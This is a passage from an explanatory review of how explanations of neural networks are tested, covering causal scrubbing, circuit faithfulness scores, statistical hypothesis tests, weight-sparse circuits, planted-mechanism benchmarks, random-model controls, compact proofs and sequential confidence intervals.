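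Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This is a useful definition of non-uniqueness, but two incompatible explanations can both be true. A network may compute a variable in one layer and pass it unchanged to the next, so both locations are correct. Two different circuits may also each be able to produce the behaviour alone, just as either input to an OR gate can turn on its output. These explanations conflict only if a researcher claims that one circuit is the complete mechanism or that the other plays no part.

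Explanations at different levels of detail are also compatible, such as a coarse and a detailed description of the same sorting method. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one must be false, and making that intervention will show which. In the two-bit example, the conflict is hard to test because each interpretation has its own map, so the instruction "copy V" produces different activations in the two cases. Each interpretation correctly predicts the result of its own swap, but the swaps don't show whether the network computes either version of V when nobody intervenes.

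Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses: accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or allows people to control it, without requiring it to be the only one; adopting stricter criteria; and requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The first is reasonable for steering a model's output in situations like those tested. It is less satisfactory for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere, because two explanations that fit every tested swap may disagree about an untested input or change to the network.

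## Faithfulness scores for circuits in trained models

Most published explanations of trained language models are claims about circuits, which researchers usually test with a faithfulness score. This test takes far less work than full causal scrubbing, but it can't detect a mistake about what the parts of the circuit do.

### What a circuit test leaves out

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that searches for circuits. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections. At each one, it inserts the activation from a second prompt that does not involve the task. If the KL divergence from the intact model's output rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. For the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in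 GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

Each circuit that ACDC considers is a very restricted causal scrubbing hypothesis, in which a path through the model either matters or doesn't. Conmy and colleagues explain that the hypothesis assumes a component that matters has a different value for every input, so the test never swaps its activation. The components that don't matter all receive their activations from a single second input. Inside the circuit, the hypothesis is therefore as uninformative as the interpretation in which every node stores all its inputs.

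Suppose a researcher claims that the circuit in the three-number model consists of A, B and D. The test replaces only C's activation, so the circuit correctly passes. But it would also pass if the researcher believed that A checks whether the first number is even. Causal scrubbing would expose this mistake. On the input (5, 2, 7), it could replace A's activation with the one for a first number of 1, since 5 and 1 are both odd, and the output would change from "true" to "false". A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence for the labels researchers give to parts of a circuit, such as "name mover", and testing those labels requires separate experiments.

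Using a single second input also makes the test easier to pass, because omitted components that cancel each other still cancel after the swap, as in the example with three sine terms.

Full causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation because it unfolds the model into separate paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. In each layer, a path can go through one of the heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, and 26¹² (about 95 quadrillion) paths through the model. A hypothesis that treats most paths alike needs far fewer separate calculations, but the number rises quickly as the hypothesis becomes more detailed. Each ACDC test is quick, but the program has to run one for every connection.

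An automated search also misses components that its score fails to detect. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names in the IOI task, ACDC never found the negative name movers, because removing them improves the score. When it minimised KL divergence instead, it found them only at very low thresholds, which keep many more connections.

### How the scores change with the method

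*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much a faithfulness score depends on the details of the test. Miller and colleagues listed six choices a tester must make about the ablation alone, and found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. They then varied these and other choices on three published circuits.

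For the IOI circuit, the score is the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names in the circuit, divided by the average gap in the model. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They used mean ablation on whole components and took into account the positions in the sentence at which each component supposedly acts. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0%:

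| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components |
| Ignore the positions in the sentence | Lower |
| Use more prompts to calculate the mean activation | Higher |
| Test prompts in which the right name comes second instead of first | Higher |
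| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

The published claim specifies both connections and positions, so the most appropriate test ablates connections at particular positions. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did.

The last row of the table concerns only whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. But the circuit has 75% of the model's gap on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and these percentages average 137.5%. In the IOI data, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

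The second circuit was the docstring circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, it scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Its discoverers had resampled whole components. Miller's team points out that the discoverers might have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had used mean ablation on connections. The circuit also scored low when restricted to its stated positions, which suggests that important parts of its computation happen at other positions.

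Conmy and colleagues had already found that the docstring circuit did worse when they tested the full claim. The original researchers proposed particular connections between the heads but had no software to test them, so they tested eight heads with all the connections between them. Conmy's team reconstructed the proposed connections from the description and measured the gap between the logit of the right parameter name and that of the highest-scoring wrong one:

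| Version of the docstring model | Connections | KL divergence from the model | Average logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Only the proposed connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Circuit found by ACDC with a low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

With only the proposed connections, the highest-scoring wrong name beat the right one by 1.6 on average. The original test did not cover this part of the claim.

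The third circuit, in the language model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% with resampling and much higher with mean ablation, partly because the two methods have different baselines. Mean ablation of the entire model removes the information about the athlete, so the model is right about a third of the time by chance. With resampling, the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the fully ablated model receives evidence for a wrong answer and is never right. The original researchers were looking for where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have found the full circuit, so the low score doesn't refute their work.

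Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. They show this with a tiny model built from a known program, which calculates what share of the preceding letters are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Similarly, the correct completion of every IOI prompt is a name. To pass under zero ablation, a circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but under mean ablation it only has to choose between the names.

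Some scores differ for good reason, since zero and mean ablation test different claims. But the order of averaging and the number of prompts used to compute the mean activation don't correspond to any claim about GPT-2. If these choices decide whether a circuit passes, a pass may reflect the tester's procedure more than the model. Miller's team recommends that researchers describe their procedure precisely, ablate connections if the circuit consists of connections, and test particular positions if the circuit specifies them.

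### Circuits against a statistical standard

Even with a fixed scoring method, it is unclear what score a circuit needs to count as faithful. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues replaced informal judgement with five statistical tests. Each starts with a null hypothesis, which the tester rejects only if the data would be very unlikely under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result needed to pass |
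|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model are about equally likely to do better than the other on a random input | Keep the null |
| Independence | After the circuit's removal, the performance of the rest of the model is unrelated to the intact model's performance | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing an irrelevant one usually would | Keep the null for every connection |
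| Sufficiency | The chance that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit is below 90% | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | The chance that removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one is at most 90% | Reject the null |

The minimality test requires connections known to be irrelevant. Shi and colleagues create them by adding a random path to the circuit and assuming it contributes nothing.

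They applied the three strictest tests to six circuits. Two belong to small models that other researchers had built from known programs, and four to trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the share of x's (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a list (built) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
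| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained model passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. The IOI circuit failed the independence test, which means the rest of the model still contained information relevant to the task. Backup components outside a circuit could cause such a failure. The greater-than circuit failed the minimality test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections without making it less faithful.

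The circuits did better on the two more lenient tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random selection of connections from outside it. The circuits therefore contain parts that matter for their tasks. But a circuit could lack an essential part and still do much better than a random one, so these results are weak evidence that the circuits are the mechanisms behind those tasks.

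In the partial necessity test, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened only when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt with a few words changed, not with zero ablation. Shi's team concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

These tests can also pass bad circuits. In the first three, a circuit passes unless there is strong evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. For example, the equivalence test tolerates a circuit that does better than the model on 40% to 60% of inputs, so a circuit that does better on only 20% should fail. But with 20 inputs, a simple binomial test at the 5% level would reject this circuit only if it did better on three or fewer, so it would pass about 59% of the time. With 200 inputs, it would almost never pass. Shi and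 colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests pass a bad circuit.

The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each input, not by how much. Errors can therefore cancel, as they do in an average loss. A circuit that is far too confident on half the inputs and not nearly confident enough on the rest would pass, even though its output is wrong every time.

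### Circuits in models trained to be sparse

The failures in GPT-2 might mean that ordinary models are too tangled to have small circuits. Gao and colleagues designed their weight-sparse models to avoid this problem. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each part of a circuit in these models is a single neuron or a channel through which a layer reads or writes information, so the parts are also much smaller than attention heads.

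The team wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer. The program mean-ablated every part outside the circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The complete circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections.

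Gao and colleagues also ablated each circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task fell severely. So the circuits were necessary for the tasks, as well as sufficient under mean ablation.

The team nevertheless writes that its circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing was harmless on some tasks but not on others. Even without these swaps, resampling the supposedly unimportant activations was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation in early experiments.

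Gao's team argues that mean ablation is still a reasonable substitute. In reply to Redwood Research's objections, the team says that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts. In that case, they should hurt performance much more often than they help, making circuits look worse on average. To reduce the risk that the rest of the model merely responds to missing variation, the team checks that removing the circuit destroys performance.

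The argument is reasonable for a circuit that a researcher has chosen in advance, but weaker for one found by a search. The search tries many combinations of ablations and keeps those with good scores, so it will favour cases where unnatural states improve the score, even if such cases are rare. Suppose four parts of a model add 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the logit of some word. These contributions cancel, so the model has no preference for that word. Removing the last two parts leaves a contribution of 3, and the word becomes likely. Twenty parts can be kept or removed in more than a million combinations, and these models have thousands of parts.

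### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Jacob Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such problems. He trained two-layer models on simple stories, wrote his own version of the circuit search, and reproduced most of the original result. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary one, and the circuits looked easy to understand. He then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

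One task was to continue sentences such as "when mia was at the park" with "she" or "he". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense ones, "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that gave the nonsense answer a probability of around 95%. The ordinary task needed about 10 parts for a similar loss, so the nonsense was harder to produce. Still, a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to show that the model performs the task.

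Conmy and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem in 2023. They scrambled a trained network's weights so that it no longer continued repeated patterns, then searched it for a circuit that did. All three search methods did much better on the intact network, but the two that use gradients to choose components also had some success on the scrambled one, mainly with zero ablation.

Drori also found that a circuit solved a real task differently from the model. When the model chooses between "he" and "she", one of its attention heads attends from the end of the sentence to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. This still worked because the search had kept only parts that respond strongly to names, so the other words contributed almost nothing. The circuit therefore omitted the step by which the model finds the name.

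Some parts functioned differently in the circuit than in the intact model. In a circuit for choosing between a full stop and a question mark, one neuron separated questions from statements. In the intact model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. A researcher who inspected the neuron only inside the circuit would have misdescribed its role in the intact model, and the circuit's low loss would have seemed to confirm the description.

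The last experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every sentence used for the search, the two people had different genders, so two rules fit equally well: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the one that doesn't match the second. The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss on the search data. Many of the resulting circuits were still wrong about the model, because they followed the second rule and gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

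Layer normalisation, which also causes some self-repair, explains part of the problem, because removing most of a model magnifies whatever the circuit contributes. When Drori fixed the normalisation divisor at its value in the intact model, the circuits needed many more parts to reach the same loss. The new circuits did better on same-gender sentences in his larger model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the divisor doesn't fully solve the problem.

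Gao's team used mean ablation, but Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, although it required around 100 parts just to choose between "he" and "she". His results therefore don't show that the circuits in the original study are wrong. He criticizes only the search for circuits, not sparse training. But his experiments undermine the assumption that the smallest circuit with a low loss is the best explanation.

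Other methods that look for simple explanations can fail similarly. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute network trained to reproduce a model's internal calculations with more readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests one on a small logical model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of separate single steps, which matches the model's behaviour but hides how the model produces it. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) studies individual weights across all the training data instead of circuits for single tasks, because a component may have different functions on different kinds of input.

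### Whether faithful explanations are attainable

These studies show that false acceptance happens in trained models and not only in constructed examples, but none gives a general rate at which wrong circuits pass. To estimate one, researchers would need many circuits already known to be right or wrong, which they rarely have outside models with planted circuits. Miller's and Shi's teams each examined a handful of published circuits. The 77 successful searches come closest to giving a rate, but they cover one task in one model, and Drori chose the sentences so that a wrong rule would fit.

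Buck Shlegeris, who helped invent causal scrubbing, later came to think faithful explanations are infeasible for any non-toy model. A reply cited small models whose explanations had held up. The two positions are compatible, because success with small models doesn't show whether the approach works for larger ones.

The evidence so far mostly favours Shlegeris's view. The circuits in GPT-2 small failed every strict test that Shi's team applied. Gao and colleagues made their models as easy to understand as they could and chose tasks as simple as closing a quotation mark, but they still fell short of causal scrubbing's standard. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect to explain the most advanced models fully in this way. They also think more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that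 have no simple description.

Faithful explanations may still be possible, but researchers disagree about how strict the standard should be. Gao's team believes that full confidence in a circuit will require some form of causal scrubbing. Drori thinks such methods are on the right track but may be too strict. An explanation that falls short of the standard can still be useful. The circuit for counting brackets needed manual adjustments, and the researchers who found it were only "reasonably confident" in it. Yet it correctly predicted two kinds of mistake that the full model would make.

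## Ways to detect or reduce false acceptance

Comparing outputs on every input before averaging exposes errors that would otherwise cancel, but a hypothesis can still pass if it leaves out two components with opposite effects. Researchers have also proposed searching for what a hypothesis omits, trying the test on models whose mechanism they already know, running it on models that have learned nothing, replacing average scores with worst-case proofs, and measuring how much of a score is due to chance.

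### Opponents who add to the hypothesis

When Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, it also proposed a way to catch incomplete hypotheses, and gave much of the credit to the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation. An opponent names some structure in the model that the hypothesis leaves out, and the tester adds it to the hypothesis and runs causal scrubbing again. If the average loss changes considerably in either direction, the original hypothesis omitted something important.

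To add the structure, the tester joins the researcher's hypothesis with the opponent's. The join stores both sets of values at each node and allows a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. The opponent can therefore block swaps that the researcher's hypothesis allows but can't permit new ones.

In the earlier model with a suppressor, a hypothesis that mentions only A recovers 100% of the loss because B adds 2.8 to the logit gap and S subtracts 2.8. The table shows what happens, on examples where the model's rule is right, when the opponent adds the missing components:

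| Components the joined hypothesis preserves | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A (no addition) | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| A and B | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| A and S | −0.6 | 1.04 |
| A, B and S | 2.2 | 0.11 |

Adding only B or only S changes the loss and exposes the omission, but adding both restores the original loss. An opponent who always proposed the most complete hypothesis would therefore miss the omission.

The opponent can also ask the tester to draw two activations from the same input. In the earlier example with two features, drawing both halves of the interference from the same input lowers the score of the hypothesis that ignores x₂ from 100% to 50%. In the EASY and HARD guessing game, adding the mode to the false hypothesis lowers the mean reward from 2.625 to its true value of 0.25.

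Redwood Research expected this check to resolve all of its own counterexamples, but it does not resolve the sum with an offset of 2, where the false hypothesis ignores a last element of +1 or −1. After a swap, the error is:

Scrubbed error = 2 + (last element drawn) − (original last element)

This is never negative. Whatever the opponent adds in a join, causal scrubbing still draws +1 and −1 equally often overall, so the last two terms both average 0 and the scrubbed error remains 2.

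An opponent exposes this mistake by choosing the single most damaging swap the hypothesis allows, without adding anything to the hypothesis. If every last element becomes +1, the error stays at 2 on inputs that already ended in +1 but rises to 4 on the rest, for an average of 3. A join can't have this effect because it still draws at random from each group of equivalent inputs.

Worst-case swaps heavily penalize hypotheses that leave out only noise. In the earlier example of a disturbance that affects half the inputs, random replacement keeps the average error at 1, but an opponent who always picks a disturbed input raises it to 2. A researcher who considers the noise irrelevant would think it unfair to reject the hypothesis for this increase.

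Neither kind of opponent can challenge a hypothesis that permits no swaps, because there are no swaps to forbid or choose. They also can't detect invented steps that never affect the output, or distinguish two features that coincide throughout the dataset.

The main drawback is the computation needed to search for damaging additions. Each proposed addition needs another scrubbed run, and 30 omitted components can form more than a billion combinations. Redwood Research guesses, but has not proved, that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. A damaging addition may exist even if an opponent finds none.

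Researchers often rewrite a model's graph before stating a hypothesis, and an unsolved technical problem arises if the opponent wants to rewrite it in an incompatible way. The researcher might write a sum as (a + b) + c and the opponent as a + (b + c). The researcher's graph then has no node for b + c, and the opponent's has none for a + b, so the tester can't form the join by matching nodes. In more complicated cases there may be no way to combine the graphs. ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it, and Redwood Research considered the gap serious because rewriting is so useful in practice.

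### Models with a planted mechanism

To measure how often false hypotheses pass, a tester needs to know which hypotheses are false. One solution is to build models around a known mechanism. The tool Tracr, for instance, converts short programs into transformers that carry them out. But most weights and activations in these transformers are zero, so they differ greatly from trained models.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models to use known mechanisms. Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

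Interchange intervention training teaches a network to respond to swapped activations as an interpretation predicts. The resulting models had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on validation data, but components outside the planted circuit still affected their output. A tester who relied on IIA would therefore have wrongly accepted the claim that only the circuit affected the output.

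An interpretation can have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even when it leaves out nodes that affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and only one of its three nodes belongs to the planted circuit. That node supplies 3x, the other two supply x and −x, and the network adds all three to 2. Replacing the circuit node's value with its value from another input changes the output exactly as the interpretation predicts, so IIA is perfect. But replacing the value of either of the other nodes also changes the output, even though the interpretation gives them no role.

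Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in output when they swapped a component outside the circuit. They trained each of the 16 models in their main evaluation until swaps inside and outside the circuit both gave the right output every time on validation data. Components outside the circuit then had little effect.

With such models, a tester can score deliberately wrong hypotheses. If 12 of 200 wrong hypotheses recover at least 90% of the loss, the false acceptance rate at that threshold is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The tester also needs to score correct hypotheses, because a threshold that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. The earlier experiment on the order of adding four digits did this on a small scale, and all 22 wrong orders scored worse than the correct ones.

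The measured false acceptance rate depends heavily on which wrong hypotheses the tester writes. Hypotheses that name components at random will nearly always fail the test. Hypotheses that omit one component or give one a slightly wrong label are more like the mistakes researchers make, so a rate based on them would be more useful.

Gupta and colleagues used their benchmark to compare algorithms that search for circuits. They measured how well each algorithm distinguished connections in the planted circuit from other connections. ACDC clearly did better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. Planted circuits can therefore reveal differences that published circuits don't, but this comparison doesn't give a false acceptance rate for resampling tests.

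It is also uncertain how well such a rate would transfer to ordinary models. Some evidence suggests that the planted models are realistic. Their weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinarily trained models, and when the components that ACDC rejects are ablated, their accuracy changes more like that of ordinary models than the accuracy of Tracr models does. But each planted model is very small and performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't find it in a leading language model.

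Success on the benchmark, however, is weak evidence about larger models, because the training removes many causes of false acceptance. Components outside the circuit should have no effect, so the benchmark models should have few of the backups, suppressors and cancelling contributions that researchers found in GPT-2. A false acceptance rate measured on these models would probably underestimate the rate for ordinary ones.

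Gupta and colleagues' evidence that the planted circuit is right also depends on resampling, since it is mainly that the model passes their swaps. Their penalty, as they define it, applies to one outside component at a time, so two components that can each make up for the loss of the other could escape it. When they used zero ablation instead, components outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable. Tracr's mechanisms don't have this problem because they are correct by construction.

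### Models that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the chance that some would match by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs controls, and shows why with a randomly initialised version of BERT, a language model. In an experiment on 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the untrained model's activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this with better than chance accuracy. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but it would not help with a score that is far better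 than chance yet no better than a random network's.

The remedy is to apply the whole method, including any search, to both the trained model and a number of random ones. If the tester uses B random models and r of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is:

p = (r + 1) / (B + 1)

Suppose a trained model has an IIA of 93%, and the best of 20 random models reaches 71%. Then r is 0 and p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random model reached 95%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level.

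Randomising all the weights is only one possible control, and different controls answer different questions:

| Control | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The architecture and the search are enough to produce the score |
| Randomise the weights of one block | The score does not depend on what that block learned |
| Rotate a layer's activations at random | The score does not depend on the individual neurons |
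| Shuffle the labels | The method can fit labels that have no connection to the input |
| Use a partly trained model | The score does not depend on what the model learned later |

Makelov and colleagues randomised a single block in their GPT-2 experiment. A control that randomised all the weights would reject the non-linear alignment maps that fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly. Several of these controls need no retraining and at most one run of the model per input, but repeating a compute-heavy search 20 times still takes a lot of compute.

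Untrained models are less useful as controls for causal scrubbing itself. An untrained model's loss is usually close to its shuffled-label loss, so there is almost no difference to recover, which makes the percentage of loss recovered unstable. A partly trained model that can already do some of the task may be a better control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing these controls "a low bar". A false hypothesis can pass because of something the model really learned. For example, an explanation that mislabels a question-mark detector as a question detector will score well on the trained model and badly on random ones, so the control will not expose the mistake.

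A random model also cannot help a researcher choose between two explanations that both fit the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this the deeper problem, with two sources. Probes and other methods that predict something from activations often have too little evidence to determine one answer, and limiting the permitted explanations can help. Methods that intervene on a model often find several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, and the main remedy is a richer set of interventions. Each intervention can only rule explanations out, so testing fewer can never reduce the number that fit perfectly. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them.

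### Proofs that assume the worst

A resampling test replaces the unexplained parts of a model with typical values, which can improve its performance by chance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead assume that the unexplained parts take the values that would hurt performance most. This method, which they call pessimal ablation, gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

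Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a certain margin is positive, and the margin is the sum of a part covered by an explanation and an unexplained remainder. With a correct explanation, the covered part is always 5 and the remainder is between −1 and 1, so the margin is at least 4, which proves that the model is always right. A false explanation might cover a part that is always 1 and leave a remainder between 3 and 5. If the proof establishes only that the remainder's absolute value is at most 5, it can't rule out a margin of −4, so it guarantees only that the model's accuracy is at least 0%, which is true but useless.

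More formally, the researchers write a program C that calculates a number from a model's weights, and prove that:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every model M

The explanation helps in choosing which shortcuts C should take, but the proof does not assume that the explanation is true. An error in the explanation can therefore only make the shortcuts less effective. Unlike in causal scrubbing, ignoring a correlation cannot make the model look better than it is.

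Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The models attend more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

The simplest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no explanation. Another separates the different routes through the model, which allows it to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also rely on how the attention head works:

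| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the routes through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two parts of the model further | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 4 million | Almost 0% |

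The refinement in the fourth row applies to two quantities that depend on the same number in the input. Suppose the first quantity is 0 and the second is 10 for one input number, and the values are swapped for another. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that uses the lowest value of each separately can only guarantee a sum of at least 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this gap by moving the average of one quantity into the other before looking for the worst case.

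They also compared models using the same type of proof. Some proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. These proofs tended to give stronger guarantees for models where this was closer to the truth, but even in the clearest case, the relationship accounted for only about 41% of the variation between models.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any source. The strength of the proof's guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof reflects the explanation's simplicity. The proof must be short because a strong guarantee alone doesn't show that an explanation is right. Checking every input gives the strongest guarantee without any explanation. Even a short proof covers only the behaviour it proves, so a researcher could add an invented step to the explanation that the proof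 never uses, and the guarantee would be the same.

The greater obstacle is scale, because a worst-case proof must assume that the small unexplained errors throughout a network all add up, although they usually cancel to some extent. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but the worst case is 100. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

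They also haven't applied the method to models with MLPs or layer normalisation, and they chose sequences of four numbers because checking every longer sequence was impractical. Replacing worst-case reasoning with assumptions about typical errors might allow proofs about larger models, but the result would no longer be guaranteed, so false acceptance would again be possible.

### Intervals that allow repeated checking

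A hypothesis can also pass because a tester stops sampling when the results happen to look favourable. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every 100 swaps, and stops as soon as it looks favourable, has many chances to accept a wrong hypothesis.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for this situation. The tester must first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and use a score between 0 and 1. If the score is whether a network and its interpretation agree after a swap, the average is IIA.

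If the sample size is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests, n, needed for the average to be within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 2 percentage points and 95% confidence, n is 3.689 / 0.0008, or 4,612 after rounding up. To allow checking at any time, Asiaee divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, giving larger sizes a smaller share. The margin after 4,612 tests is then about 4.8 points, and reaching 2 points takes roughly 31,000 tests.

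Another method needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, the tester imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore rule out any value against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. In 500 simulated runs with frequent checking, these intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

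Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The experiment reduced one layer from 512 units to 256 and measured whether the smaller network still gave the same answer as the original after matching swaps. Each remaining unit had either a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped:

| How the smaller network was made | Agreement, 10% chance | Tests to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Tests to certify 90%, betting | Agreement, 50% chance |
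|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most variable units | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 | 52.1% |

The result depends largely on the choice of interventions. All three networks qualify for a 90% certificate when swaps are rare, but none does when half the units are swapped. Even the randomly chosen units get a certificate when swaps are rare. That certificate is correct for those swaps, but it is no evidence that these units are special. The choice of score also matters when swaps are frequent. In a separate comparison, agreement was 67.4% when scored by matching answers and 57.8% when scored using KL divergence, and the intervals did not overlap.

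The intervals can also show whether one method is better than another. At the 50% setting, the merged network disagreed with the original about 3.3 percentage points less often than the random one. The Hoeffding margin for this difference was 6.7 points, too wide to rule out zero difference, but the betting margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough to do so.

A tester who compares many candidate explanations needs stricter intervals. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the fixed-size calculation above requires 10,368 tests per candidate instead of 4,612.

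The tester can also choose mostly interventions that seem likely to fail, then weight the results so that the average still describes the original claim. In Asiaee's experiments, this did not reduce the typical number of tests. Ruling out a score of 70% took a median of 118 tests with the better of two targeted methods, compared with 88 with ordinary sampling. Certifying 90% took 1,708 with the better targeted method for that task, compared with 1,217.

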